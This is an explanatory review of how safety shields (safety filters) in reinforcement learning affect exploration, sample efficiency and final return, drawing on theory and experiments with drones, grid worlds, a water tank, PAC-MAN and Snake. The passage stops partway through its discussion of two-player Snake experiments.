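# How safety shields affect exploration, sample efficiency and final performance in reinforcement learning

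## What a shield changes in training, and how its effects are measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. A safety shield is a component that blocks or replaces the agent's unsafe actions during training and often afterwards. Control engineers call this a safety filter or run time assurance. A shield is meant to prevent accidents, but it also changes the experience the agent learns from, which affects how quickly the agent learns and how well it eventually performs.

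### Learning by trial and error

At each step, the agent observes the state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the goal of training as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

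Take a drone that delivers packages on a grid of city blocks. The state is the cell it occupies, the actions are the four compass directions, and wind may push it into a cell it did not aim for. It earns a reward for a delivery and a penalty for hitting a building. Training proceeds in episodes: the drone starts somewhere, flies until it delivers, crashes or runs out of time, and then starts again. The total reward of an episode is the return. Many studies discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

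G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

At first the agent doesn't know which actions earn reward, so it has to try them. Commonly, it takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one otherwise. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an exploration probability of 0.05, so about five moves in every hundred are random. Next to a building, one random move can cause a crash. Penalties for crashing help only in part, because the agent must normally crash, probably many times, before it learns from them.

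Agents can fail very often when they train without a filter. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained simulated quadrotor drones to fly a figure of eight. Without a filter or penalties, the drones broke a constraint in 82.8% of training steps. The most effective penalty reduced this only to 67.0%, while a filter reduced it to about 0.2%. Violations were likely in this task because the permitted space was 5% smaller than the path the drones had to follow.

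### The training loop with a shield

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (*Communications of the ACM*, November 2025), is the best general account of the method for practitioners. It distinguishes two designs. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, an approach many researchers call action masking. A post-shield lets the agent choose first, then replaces the choice if it is unsafe.

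Both designs need a way to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, state the usual rule exactly. The risk of taking action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′, h − 1)

The sum runs over all states s′ that could come next, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of each. The lookahead horizon is h, and p(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from s′ over the remaining h − 1 steps. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. One of their code examples uses a horizon of 15 steps and a threshold of 0.05.

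The formula assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible after the action, which a learning agent may not do. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes four moves, each time choosing between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. With a threshold of 0.1, the shield permits the risky action at every move, because a cautious agent could still avoid all further risk. An agent that takes it four times runs a total risk of about 34%. They accept this because the alternative, a shield that tracks risks already taken, tends to be conservative and hard to compute. A threshold above zero therefore limits the risk of each decision but not of the whole episode, so even a correctly built shield may let violations through.

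Sometimes no action meets the threshold, for example when a gust has carried the drone into a corner where every direction is dangerous. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then allows only the action or actions with the lowest risk. Another option mentioned in the survey is a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing.

When training uses a pre-shield, Pranger and Könighofer's software computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training begins.

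1. The environment supplies an observation, and the software translates it into a state of the safety model. This model can be much smaller than the full environment, because it leaves out whatever has no bearing on safety.
2. The shield looks up the risk of each action in that state and marks those within the threshold as allowed.
3. The agent chooses among the allowed actions, by its current policy or at random.
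4. The environment carries out the action and returns a reward and a new observation.
5. The agent updates its policy.

The agent still explores at random, but only among the actions the shield allows. The learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions, and several popular algorithms have versions that do.

A post-shield works with any algorithm, since the agent chooses from the full set of actions as if no shield were there. The shield then looks up the risk of the chosen action and lets it through if the risk is within the threshold. Otherwise, the shield substitutes a fixed safe action, the least risky action, or the safe action that the agent rates highest. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proposed that the agent submit a ranking of actions, which lets the shield take the next best.

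In their survey, Könighofer and colleagues warn that a naive post-shield can harm learning. Overwriting actions may slow exploration, so they recommend a replacement close to the agent's own choice. It can also lead the algorithm to credit a reward to the wrong action. If the drone heads for a wall, but the shield turns it aside and it goes on to deliver its package, an algorithm that records the drone's original choice will wrongly learn that flying at the wall earned the reward. Their solution is to credit the reward to the action the shield executed.

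Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that that remedy does not suit on-policy algorithms, which learn only from data generated by the current policy and so must record the action the agent proposed. The agent then learns as though the shield were part of the environment, so flying at walls appears harmless. Off-policy algorithms, which can learn from data produced by other policies, can record either action. Another option is to reduce the reward whenever the shield intervenes, in proportion to the size of the correction.

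Papers use the terms "pre-shield" and "post-shield" differently. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) uses "pre-shield" for a shield that operates during training and "post-shield" for one added after training. Its finding that pre-shielded agents outperformed post-shielded ones is therefore about when to apply the shield, not whether to mask actions or replace them.

### What the studies measure

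The most direct measure of a shield's effect is the number of violations during training, meaning events that the safety specification forbids. Some studies count the episodes with at least one violation, while others report the share of steps with one. Return cannot replace these measures. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's test worlds, an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava, earning 1 for reaching the goal and losing 1 for falling in. The unshielded agent settled at a reasonable return but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

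The second measure is sample efficiency, or how little experience the agent needs to reach a given return. The result depends heavily on which return the researchers pick. In the quadrotor study, agents that trained with the filter and started every episode from a safe state passed a return of 200, out of a possible 250, in 2.5 times fewer steps than agents trained in the standard way. In the same experiment, they reached 80% of their own final return ten times faster. The first figure is the safer basis for comparison because it uses the same target return for all agents.

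Researchers can also test the quality of the finished policy with the shield active or removed. The results can differ greatly, as these figures from Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues show. The weights set how heavily training penalised violations or, for the filtered agents, corrections.

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
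| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

With the filter on, the agents that trained with it did slightly better, though the differences are small compared with the spread of about 14 points in each result. With the filter off, two of the three could hardly follow the path, because they had learned to fly with a device that caught their mistakes. A heavier penalty on corrections mostly removed this dependence, but unevenly, with a spread of 50 points in that result. Every variant still broke constraints without the filter.

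*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar reversal in a two-player snake game. All the shielded agents scored better than the unshielded agent during training, but they scored worse than it once the experimenters removed the shields. This matters a great deal if the shield is only a training aid, but little if it stays on permanently, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume.

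A final safety test needs enough episodes to tell low failure rates apart. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the average return and the share of test runs that meet the specification, and calculates that share from 15 episodes. Each failure changes the share by almost seven percentage points, so 15 episodes are too few to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk.

### Episodes, steps and computing time

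The result of a learning-speed comparison can also depend on whether researchers measure training in episodes or steps. A crash usually ends an episode, so a shield that prevents crashes makes episodes longer and gives the agent more steps of experience in each one.

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) trained agents on seven tasks and plotted their progress in three units. One task was a simulated car on a walled track, where an episode ended when the car hit a wall or after 45 steps. Suppose, for illustration, that an unshielded car crashes after 15 steps on average and a shielded one always lasts the full 45. In 4,500 steps, the unshielded car gets 300 episodes and the shielded car gets 100. If both have learned equally well, the shield looks three times as efficient when progress is measured in episodes, but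 makes no difference when it is measured in steps.

In experiments by Waga and colleagues, shielded agents usually needed about as many episodes as unshielded ones to reach a similar return, and fewer in some tasks, such as keeping a water tank from overflowing or running dry. That advantage mostly disappeared when training was measured in steps, and in two tasks the shielded agents sometimes needed more steps. They also usually took much more computing time. The complete run for the water tank took about 1,860 seconds without a shield and 6,080 with one, and the run for a small grid world took 177 and 4,549. The shield required unusually heavy computation because the researchers rebuilt it repeatedly from data during training, so these times are a poor guide to shields that engineers compute once in advance.

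The quadrotor study had a similar result. Each training step took about five times as long with all the modifications, mainly because the filter solved an optimisation problem at every step. Training needed 2.5 times fewer steps but still took roughly twice as long. The overhead fell to about 13% in a more detailed simulation, where each step was already slow. The number of steps matters most on a physical robot, where each step takes real time and wears out parts, while computing time matters most in a fast simulator. The number of episodes is the least reliable of the three measures for judging a shield, because the shield changes how long episodes last.

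### Two opposing expectations

Researchers have long held two views of how a shield should affect learning, both of which are described in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Many authors assume that hard safety constraints interfere with learning and limit the final policy, but in several reported experiments, filters made exploration more efficient. Oh and colleagues prove that a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce long-run return.

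A shield may speed up learning because most failures teach an agent little about how to succeed. An agent that crashes early never sees the later parts of the task, and it gets no reward if the only reward comes at the end. A shield keeps the agent going, and the agent doesn't have to learn what to avoid. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a demonstration in which a drone had to deliver a package while a second drone tried to collide with it. The shielded agent never had a collision and learned the task in a fraction of the time, though the unshielded agent eventually achieved a similar reward. The shield handled collision avoidance, which was the hard part of the task.

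Shields may slow learning because failures can be informative. Könighofer and colleagues, who advocate shielding, concede that visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalise and understand its task. A shield keeps the agent out of those states. An over-conservative shield, which also blocks actions that are safe enough, may prevent the agent from finding the best route as well.

Their second demonstration produced both effects in one small environment. A drone had to deliver a package past buildings, in wind that blew it off course 5% of the time, under shields with a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0.00, 0.03 and 0.05. The unshielded agent learned the shortest and narrowest path, which had a relatively high risk of a crash. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the agents still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls, and they learned faster and collected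 more reward than the unshielded agent. The shield with a threshold of 0.00 blocked the route between the buildings, so its agent flew the long way round. That agent had the fewest violations but ended with a lower reward than the two shielded agents that were allowed a small risk.

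## What theory predicts about learning speed and final return

Most theoretical results on shields address whether a shielded agent converges to a good policy given unlimited training, and few address how quickly it converges.

### Convergence with a shield in the loop

Researchers usually model a task's states, actions and rewards as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Some algorithms, such as Q-learning, provably converge on the best policy for any finite process of this kind. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. Its convergence proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state and to make ever smaller corrections to its estimates.

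In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues extended convergence guarantees to shielded agents by treating the shield and the environment as one larger process, whose states each combine an environment state with a shield state. A pre-shield removes actions from some of these states, while a post-shield keeps every action but gives unsafe ones the consequences of their replacements. Both result in an ordinary decision process, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary processes also converges on this one.

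One condition of the argument is that the shield's rule for replacing actions stays fixed over time. The rule can be random, and it can depend on the state and on the agent's ranking of actions, but its probabilities for a given state and ranking must not change. Otherwise the same action in the same state would have different consequences early and late in training, and no single decision process would describe both.

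The learner must also be able to observe the shield's state. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' test problems, a water tank's valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, so the shield tracks when the valve last switched. An agent that sees only the water level could not always tell whether closing the valve would work. The learner doesn't need to observe the shield's state if the environment's current state already determines which actions the shield allows, as with a rule against touching walls.

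*RECREG* (2026) relaxes the first condition for Q-learning. Its proof allows the shield's judgements to change during training and treats each wrong judgement as an error in the agent's update. If those errors shrink to zero, the agent's estimates converge to the same values as under the correct shield.

In every case, the agent converges on the best policy that the shield permits, which may be worse than the best policy overall. A shield only removes options, so it can never raise the best achievable return. How much it lowers that return depends on the shield's model. For example, the shield for a 100-litre water tank might use a model that allows for an inflow of up to 2 litres a second and no outflow. It therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. If some water always flows out in reality, part of this caution is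 unnecessary. If the tank's heater also runs most cheaply when the tank is nearly full, the best policy might reopen the valve above 93 litres to keep the level high, but the shield rules that policy out however long the agent trains.

### A filter that costs nothing in the long run

Oh and colleagues identify when a filter does not reduce a safe agent's long-run return. They start from a set of failure states that the agent must never enter. The largest safe set contains every state from which some policy is certain to avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in that set. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged.

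Their theorem applies to problems with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and it has four assumptions:

1. The states and actions form Borel spaces, a technical requirement that finite sets and ordinary continuous ranges meet. The largest safe set is closed and contains at least one state. The transition probabilities and rewards are measurable functions, which is another technical requirement.
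2. Every training episode starts inside the largest safe set.
3. The transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
4. A perfect filter exists, is measurable and does not change over time.

Three conclusions follow. The agent never fails during training, whatever algorithm it uses. An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted problems with bounded rewards also converges with the filter in place, as long as its other requirements, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. If a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, running it through the same filter gives a return within ε of the best that any safe policy can achieve.

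The proof of the last point is short. The best return V(s) that a safe policy can achieve from state s satisfies

V(s) = max over safe actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · E V(s′) ]

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and E V(s′) is the expected best return from the next state. With the filter on, the agent chooses from all actions, but the filter turns each one into a safe action and leaves the safe ones alone. The actions that reach the environment are therefore exactly the safe ones, and the maximum is the same. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the best return must be the same as well.

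This argument fails if the filter is over-conservative, because the maximum is then taken over too few actions. Oh and colleagues also compare the filtered agent only with the best policy that has no risk of failure. If a gust could blow a delivery drone into a wall from a neighbouring cell, however rarely, that cell lies outside the largest safe set. The comparison therefore excludes a policy that accepts a 1% risk for a much shorter route, and an unshielded agent that learns such a policy may well get a higher return.

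### Tests on the Circle and Goal tasks

Oh and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of benchmarks. In the Circle task, the car earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall, and crossing the wall is a violation. In the Goal task, it must drive to a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing the wall.

A perfect filter is not achievable for problems of this size, in which the car observes 40 or 72 numbers at each step. The researchers instead trained neural networks to estimate which states are safe and to provide an emergency policy that steers the car out of danger, and built two filters from them. The value-based filter relies directly on the safety estimate. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the emergency policy, and allows the action only if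 the car can come to a safe stop. This guarantees safety in these tasks, because a stationary car cannot crash.

The filtered agents learned with soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for continuous control. The baselines were an unfiltered agent that used the same algorithm and constrained policy optimization, which limits the expected number of violations but does not block actions. Each method had five runs, with 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

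The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. On Goal, the filtered agents and the unfiltered soft actor-critic agent reached about the same return. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned substantially faster than the others and finished with the highest return.

Oh and colleagues suggest that task geometry explains why the filter sped up learning less on Goal. In Circle, the car earns more by going faster close to the wall, so an agent seeking reward often hits it. The filter prevents those failures, so more of the training data comes from useful driving. In Goal, the shortest path often misses the pillars and the wall, so there is less unsafe exploration to prevent.

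The higher return on Circle does not follow from the theorem, since an unfiltered agent can drive in the same way. It suggests that the unfiltered agent settled on a worse policy and that the filter improved the search. The learning curves omit the 2 million steps used to train the filter's safety networks, which is 13 times the number of training steps allotted to Circle and 20 times the number allotted to Goal. Engineers can reuse a filter for other tasks if the dynamics and failure states stay the same, so this extra training makes more sense for a robot with many tasks than for one with a single task.

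### What a blocked route costs

A small example shows what a shield can cost relative to the best policy of any kind, including risky ones. An agent can reach a goal by a bridge or by a detour. The bridge takes 4 steps, with a 5% risk of falling over the whole crossing. The detour takes 10 steps and is safe. The goal pays 1, each step costs 0.04, and a fall costs c. Without discounting, and if any fall happens on the last step of the bridge, the expected returns are:

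Bridge: 0.95 − 4 × 0.04 − 0.05c = 0.79 − 0.05c

Detour: 1 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.60

A shield with a risk threshold of 1% blocks the bridge. This lowers the best achievable return only if 0.79 − 0.05c is greater than 0.60, which means the penalty c for a fall is below 3.8. If the penalty is larger than that, a fully trained agent without a shield would also take the detour, though it would probably fall several times before learning to.

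If the true risk is only 0.5% but the shield's estimate is still 5%, the bridge is worth 0.835 − 0.005c. Blocking it then lowers the best return by 0.235 − 0.005c for any c below 47.

| Cost of a fall (c) | Return lost if the true risk is 5% | Return lost if the true risk is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 3.8 | 0 | 0.216 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.185 |
| 47 | 0 | 0 |

A shield can reduce return and still be doing its job, because designers often add shields when the reward understates how bad an accident would be. With c at 1, the accurate shield reduces return by 0.14 to avoid a 5% risk, which many designers would accept. The inaccurate shield reduces return by 0.23 to avoid a 0.5% risk. An even stricter shield might also block the detour, leaving the agent unable to reach the goal.

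Overestimates are a particular danger when engineers estimate a shield from limited data and add a margin for what they do not know. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an upper limit on the resulting loss for a certain class of environments. If every reward lies between −Z and Z, the loss is at most

2Zε / (1 − γ)

The factor 2Z / (1 − γ) is the gap between the highest and lowest conceivable returns, so the shield can reduce the return by at most a fraction ε of that gap. This fraction shrinks as the learned model becomes more accurate. One part of ε has the form d / (d + m), where d is the error in the shield's computed risks and m is the margin between the permitted risk and the shield's estimate of the lowest achievable risk from the start. With an error of 0.01, this part is 0.05 for a margin of 0.19 but 0.2 for a margin of 0.04. The guarantee is therefore weakest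 when the designer sets the permitted risk close to the lowest achievable risk.

### Why a shield can speed up learning, or slow it down

Suppose that random exploration ends in a fatal mistake with probability 0.08 at each step, that the only reward is 30 steps away, and that an agent that survives 30 random steps has a 5% chance of reaching it. An unshielded agent survives that long in about 8% of its episodes (0.92³⁰), so it finds the reward about once in 244 episodes, compared with about once in 20 for an agent with a shield that prevents every fatal mistake.

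The gain is smaller when measured in steps. Unshielded episodes last about 11.5 steps on average, so 244 of them take around 2,800 steps, while 20 full shielded episodes take 600. Without the shield, the agent therefore needs 12 times as many episodes but less than 5 times as many steps.

The advantage also depends on how far away the reward is. If it is only 3 steps away, the unshielded agent survives long enough to reach it in 78% of episodes, so a shield can add little. The Goal task resembles this case more closely, because the car earns a little reward every time it gets nearer to its destination. The advantage should also shrink as training goes on, since an unshielded agent learns to avoid fatal mistakes by itself.

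A post-shield can also hinder learning. For continuous actions such as motor commands, it commonly replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best achievable return is the same whether the algorithm treats this correction as part of the environment or as part of the policy. However, many unsafe actions share the same closest safe action, so they have the same outcome no matter how unsafe they are. An algorithm that improves its policy by small adjustments therefore gets no signal that would lead it back towards the safe actions.

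Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. They illustrate it with a simulated quadrotor in a single fixed state. Without a safeguard, the policy reached the best action, which was safe, after 50 updates. With the safeguard treated as part of the environment, the policy kept proposing unsafe actions, and the corrected actions were not the best one either. So a theorem about the best achievable return does not guarantee that a practical algorithm will find it. Penalising the size of the correction restores the missing signal, but it also changes what the agent is optimising.

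In principle, safe exploration need not be slow. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) supports this for agents that first explore without any reward and then plan for whatever reward they are given. During exploration, the agent must, with high probability, satisfy a safety constraint in every episode. The result assumes that the agent starts with a safe policy, which is often the hardest thing to obtain.

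### Limits on total risk

The guarantees of Alshiekh and colleagues and of Oh and colleagues cover shields that rule out violations entirely. Many practical shields allow a small probability of violation, and the theory is less favourable for these. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) explains why a shield that judges risk state by state can miss its safety target or be too strict.

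In one example, an agent makes two successive choices, each between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. It then faces an unavoidable 10% chance of disaster. The limit on total risk is 20%. Taking one risky action brings the total to 19%, and taking both brings it to 27.1%, so a shield should allow either risky action but not both. A shield that uses only the current state cannot apply this rule, because the state at the second choice contains no record of the first.

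No setting of the usual threshold solves the problem. Pranger and Könighofer's rule calculates risk as if the agent acts carefully afterwards, so the risky action has a risk of 0.19 at both points. A threshold of 0.19 or more allows the action at both points, so the total risk can exceed the limit. A lower threshold blocks it at both points, although taking it once would have been acceptable.

A shield with memory of the agent's history can handle this case, but memory is not always enough. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on total risk is 50%. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one of the rooms respects the limit, but an agent that would take it in both is certain to die. The shield observes only the room the agent enters. If it allows the fatal action in both rooms, it fails to stop the agent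 that would take it in both. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that would take it only in that room and was therefore within the limit.

Heck and colleagues prove that for every safety limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where no shield can keep all agents within the limit without interfering with some that already respect it. At a limit of exactly 0, the classical shield, which permits only the safest actions, can do this.

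Their alternative builds a shield from logs of an agent's behaviour. It starts as a classical shield, then permits logged choices one at a time, as long as even the most dangerous agent it allows stays within the limit. They compared it with a shield that uses a fixed risk threshold in each state. The figures below are for agents trained to maximise reward without regard to safety, with a limit of 5%.

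| Task | Shield | Probability of a violation | Share of choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | Classical | 0% | 77% |
| Power management | Fixed threshold | 47.9% | 100% |
| Power management | Built from logs | 5.0% | 85% |
| Drone delivery, larger map | Classical | 0% | 16% |
| Drone delivery, larger map | Fixed threshold | 0% | 16% |
| Drone delivery, larger map | Built from logs | 5.0% | 26% |

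The fixed threshold had no effect in the first task and was as strict as the classical shield in the second. Heck and colleagues applied the shields to agents with fixed policies, so these figures measure how much freedom each shield leaves, not how well an agent learns under it. The log-based method may work less well for a learning agent, whose early choices are mostly random. Choices that enter the shield early use up part of the permitted risk and can keep out more useful ones later.

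Another approach gives the agent a risk budget. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) add the remaining budget to the state and let the agent choose a new budget for each possible next state. The average of the new budgets, weighted by probability, must not exceed the current one. In the coin-toss example, the agent could assign a budget of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5. The agent makes this choice before the toss, which gives the shield the information it would otherwise lack. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this method keeps the agent within the risk limit and preserves the best policy that respects it, provided that the part of the environment's dynamics relevant to safety is known.

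Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, replace that knowledge with a learned estimate of future cost. Their safety guarantee then depends on the estimate's accuracy, and they prove that the method preserves the best policy only in deterministic environments.

The budget makes the learning problem larger, which can slow the agent down. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that, when trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, agents with the budget-based shield learned slightly more slowly than unshielded agents in most tasks. The delay was much longer in two grid worlds with lava between the start and the goal and a 1% limit on the risk of falling in. The unshielded agents learned almost at once to head straight for the goal, which exceeded the risk limit, while the shielded agents had to find a bridge or a way round. The shielded agents still earned almost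 the full reward, and no task took them more than 100,000 steps. Much of their delay probably came from having to learn a harder route, since the unshielded agents never learned a policy that met the limit.

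## Training with and without a shield in small worlds with known models

Theory does not settle whether a shielded agent learns faster, or by how much. The most direct test is to train the same agent with and without a shield in a world small enough for researchers to specify exactly what is dangerous. Grid worlds and simple computer games suit this well, and research on shielded learning began with them.

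### Grid worlds, a water tank, a car and Seaquest

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, which introduced shields to reinforcement learning, includes five comparisons of training with and without a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues wrote the safety rules and a simplified model of each environment, and software computed the shield from them. Computing the shield took two seconds or less in every task for which they report a time.

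| Task | What the shield prevents | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid | Hitting a wall, staying too long on a bomb | Faster |
| 15×9 grid | Hitting a wall or another robot | Faster, but only one variant found the best path |
| Water tank | Overflowing, running dry, switching the valve too soon | Same final policy, reached sooner |
| Toy car | Hitting a wall | Faster |
| Seaquest | Running out of oxygen, surfacing without divers | None |

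In the 9×9 grid, a robot must visit coloured regions in a set order. The grid has four bombs, which the robot may cross but not stay on for more than two steps in a row. It receives a reward for completing the route and a penalty for breaking a rule. The shielded agent learned fastest. An unshielded agent with ordinary penalties eventually reached the same return, but one with very large penalties never did. Raising the penalty was therefore a poor substitute for a shield, perhaps because it taught the agent to avoid cells it needed to cross.

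In the water tank task, the shield keeps the valve shut above 93 litres. The agent has to keep the heater's energy use low, which is hard because several water levels are better than their neighbours without being the best overall. Alshiekh and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning and with SARSA, a closely related algorithm. All of them reached an optimal policy, and the shielded ones got there significantly sooner. The shield did not rule out the best policy here, though its extra caution could in principle have done so.

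The toy car earns reward for driving clockwise around a block and has to restart whenever it hits a wall. Its neural network receives the car's exact position and heading, while the shield needs only data on which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed. The unshielded car improved steadily but was still crashing when training ended.

Seaquest is an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers while dodging or destroying enemies. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing without any divers while it still had enough oxygen. The submarine never broke either rule, but it scored no better or worse than without the shield. The paper doesn't explain why. A shield can speed up learning only if it prevents failures that hold the agent back, and these rules probably covered too few of the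 ways to lose. Enemies could destroy the shielded submarine as easily as the unshielded one.

Alshiekh and colleagues do not state how many runs each learning curve is based on, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference between them is due to luck. The curves also show reward per episode, which probably overstates the shielded car's advantage because its episodes last longer.

### Several updates from one step

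In the 15×9 grid, the robot has to reach two coloured regions while another robot circles the centre. The shielded agents all had the same shield and differed only in what they learned when it intervened.

After each step, Q-learning corrects its estimate Q(s, a) for the action a that the agent took in state s:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the size of the correction. An ordinary agent makes one update per step.

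An agent with a post-shield can make more updates per step if it submits a ranked list of moves. Suppose the robot ranks north, east and south, and the first two would cause a crash. The shield rejects north and east and carries out south. The agent can then update its estimates for all three moves. The update for south uses the observed reward and next state. The updates for north and east can use the same reward, since choosing them here resulted in a move south, or they can use a penalty instead. If all three ranked moves are unsafe, the shield picks a fourth, and a single step produces four updates, compared with at most two for an agent that submits only one move.

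Only the agent that ranked three moves and received no penalty for corrections found the optimal path. The agents that submitted one move, or that received penalties, settled on worse routes. The difference must lie in how well each agent searched, because the shield left the optimal path open to all of them and, by the convergence argument, all of them should find it given unlimited and varied experience.

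More updates per step plausibly help any agent. The harm from penalties is harder to explain, especially because a penalised agent with three ranked moves did well in the 9×9 grid. The second robot may be the cause, since it can make a move dangerous at one moment and harmless at the next. If the agent's table of estimates does not separate the two cases, a penalty for the move when it is dangerous also discourages it when it is harmless.

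Without the penalty, the agent never learns that north was unsafe, so the shield must stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues recommend keeping it on even with the penalty, because the final policy may still include unsafe actions.

### PAC-MAN

The shields in those five tasks rule out violations entirely, which is impossible if the danger moves at random. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) handles this case with a shield that computes the probability of a violation. Its main test was PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase the player.

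Their shield compares each action with the safest one available. It allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

so with δ at 0.5, for example, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest. A higher δ makes this shield stricter, whereas a higher risk threshold makes the usual shield more lenient. The safest action always passes, so the agent is never left without a move. The shield also relaxes temporarily when the agent stops making progress.

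To model how the ghosts behave, the researchers watched each ghost in small mazes and counted how often it took each turn, depending on roughly where the player was. They then calculated the probability of capture over the next 10 steps. For one maze, leaving the dots out of the safety model shrank it from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². Even so, the shield for the largest maze took almost six hours to compute on one processor core.

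The player earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 for being caught. The learning algorithm, a simple form of Q-learning, used only three features of the game: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away. The figures below are averages over 300 training episodes.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score, no shield | Score, shield | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield |
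|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield helped a great deal against one ghost but much less against three. Jansen and colleagues explain that a shield that looks only 10 steps ahead cannot stop several ghosts from gradually surrounding the player. The shield still delayed capture. In the largest maze, nearly every game ended in capture, which deducted 500 points, so the average scores imply that the unshielded player collected about 370 points before capture and the shielded player about 840.

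Jansen and colleagues conclude that shielded learning needs "orders of magnitude fewer episodes", but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The averages come from training with the shield switched on, so they include every time the shield rescued a player that had learned nothing. Measuring training in episodes also favours the shielded player. Testing both trained players under the same shield would have shown how much of the gain came from learning.

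Their second test varied the number of shielded crossings in a warehouse where a forklift had to deliver packages without colliding with other forklifts. The shield was active only at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. The forklift completed 16% of its episodes without a shield, 31% with two shielded crossings and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight made very little further difference.

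### Two-player Snake

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* applied the same kind of shield to a game in which two snakes compete to eat all the apples of their own colour. A snake can also win by cutting the other off. The snakes choose a direction only at crossings, and the shield computes the risks at the next crossing while a snake is in a corridor. The computation time grew exponentially with the horizon but was always less than a second for horizons of up to 17 steps. The learning experiments used a horizon of 15 steps.

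The first agent earned 10 points for an apple and 50 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat. With the shield, it never lost through a collision, and its reward was high from the first episodes. In 100 games after training, with the shield left in place, it won 96, compared with 54 for the agent trained without a shield. But this agent's only input feature was the distance to the next apple, so the unshielded version could not learn to avoid collisions. The early jump in reward is mostly due to the shield preventing them.

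Two later agents give better evidence, because they used neural networks that received the positions of both snakes. The researchers trained them for 270,000 steps and measured progress in steps instead of episodes. They also tested "informed" shields, which gave the agent a reward of −100 for each action they blocked, and so gave it some information about the dangers.

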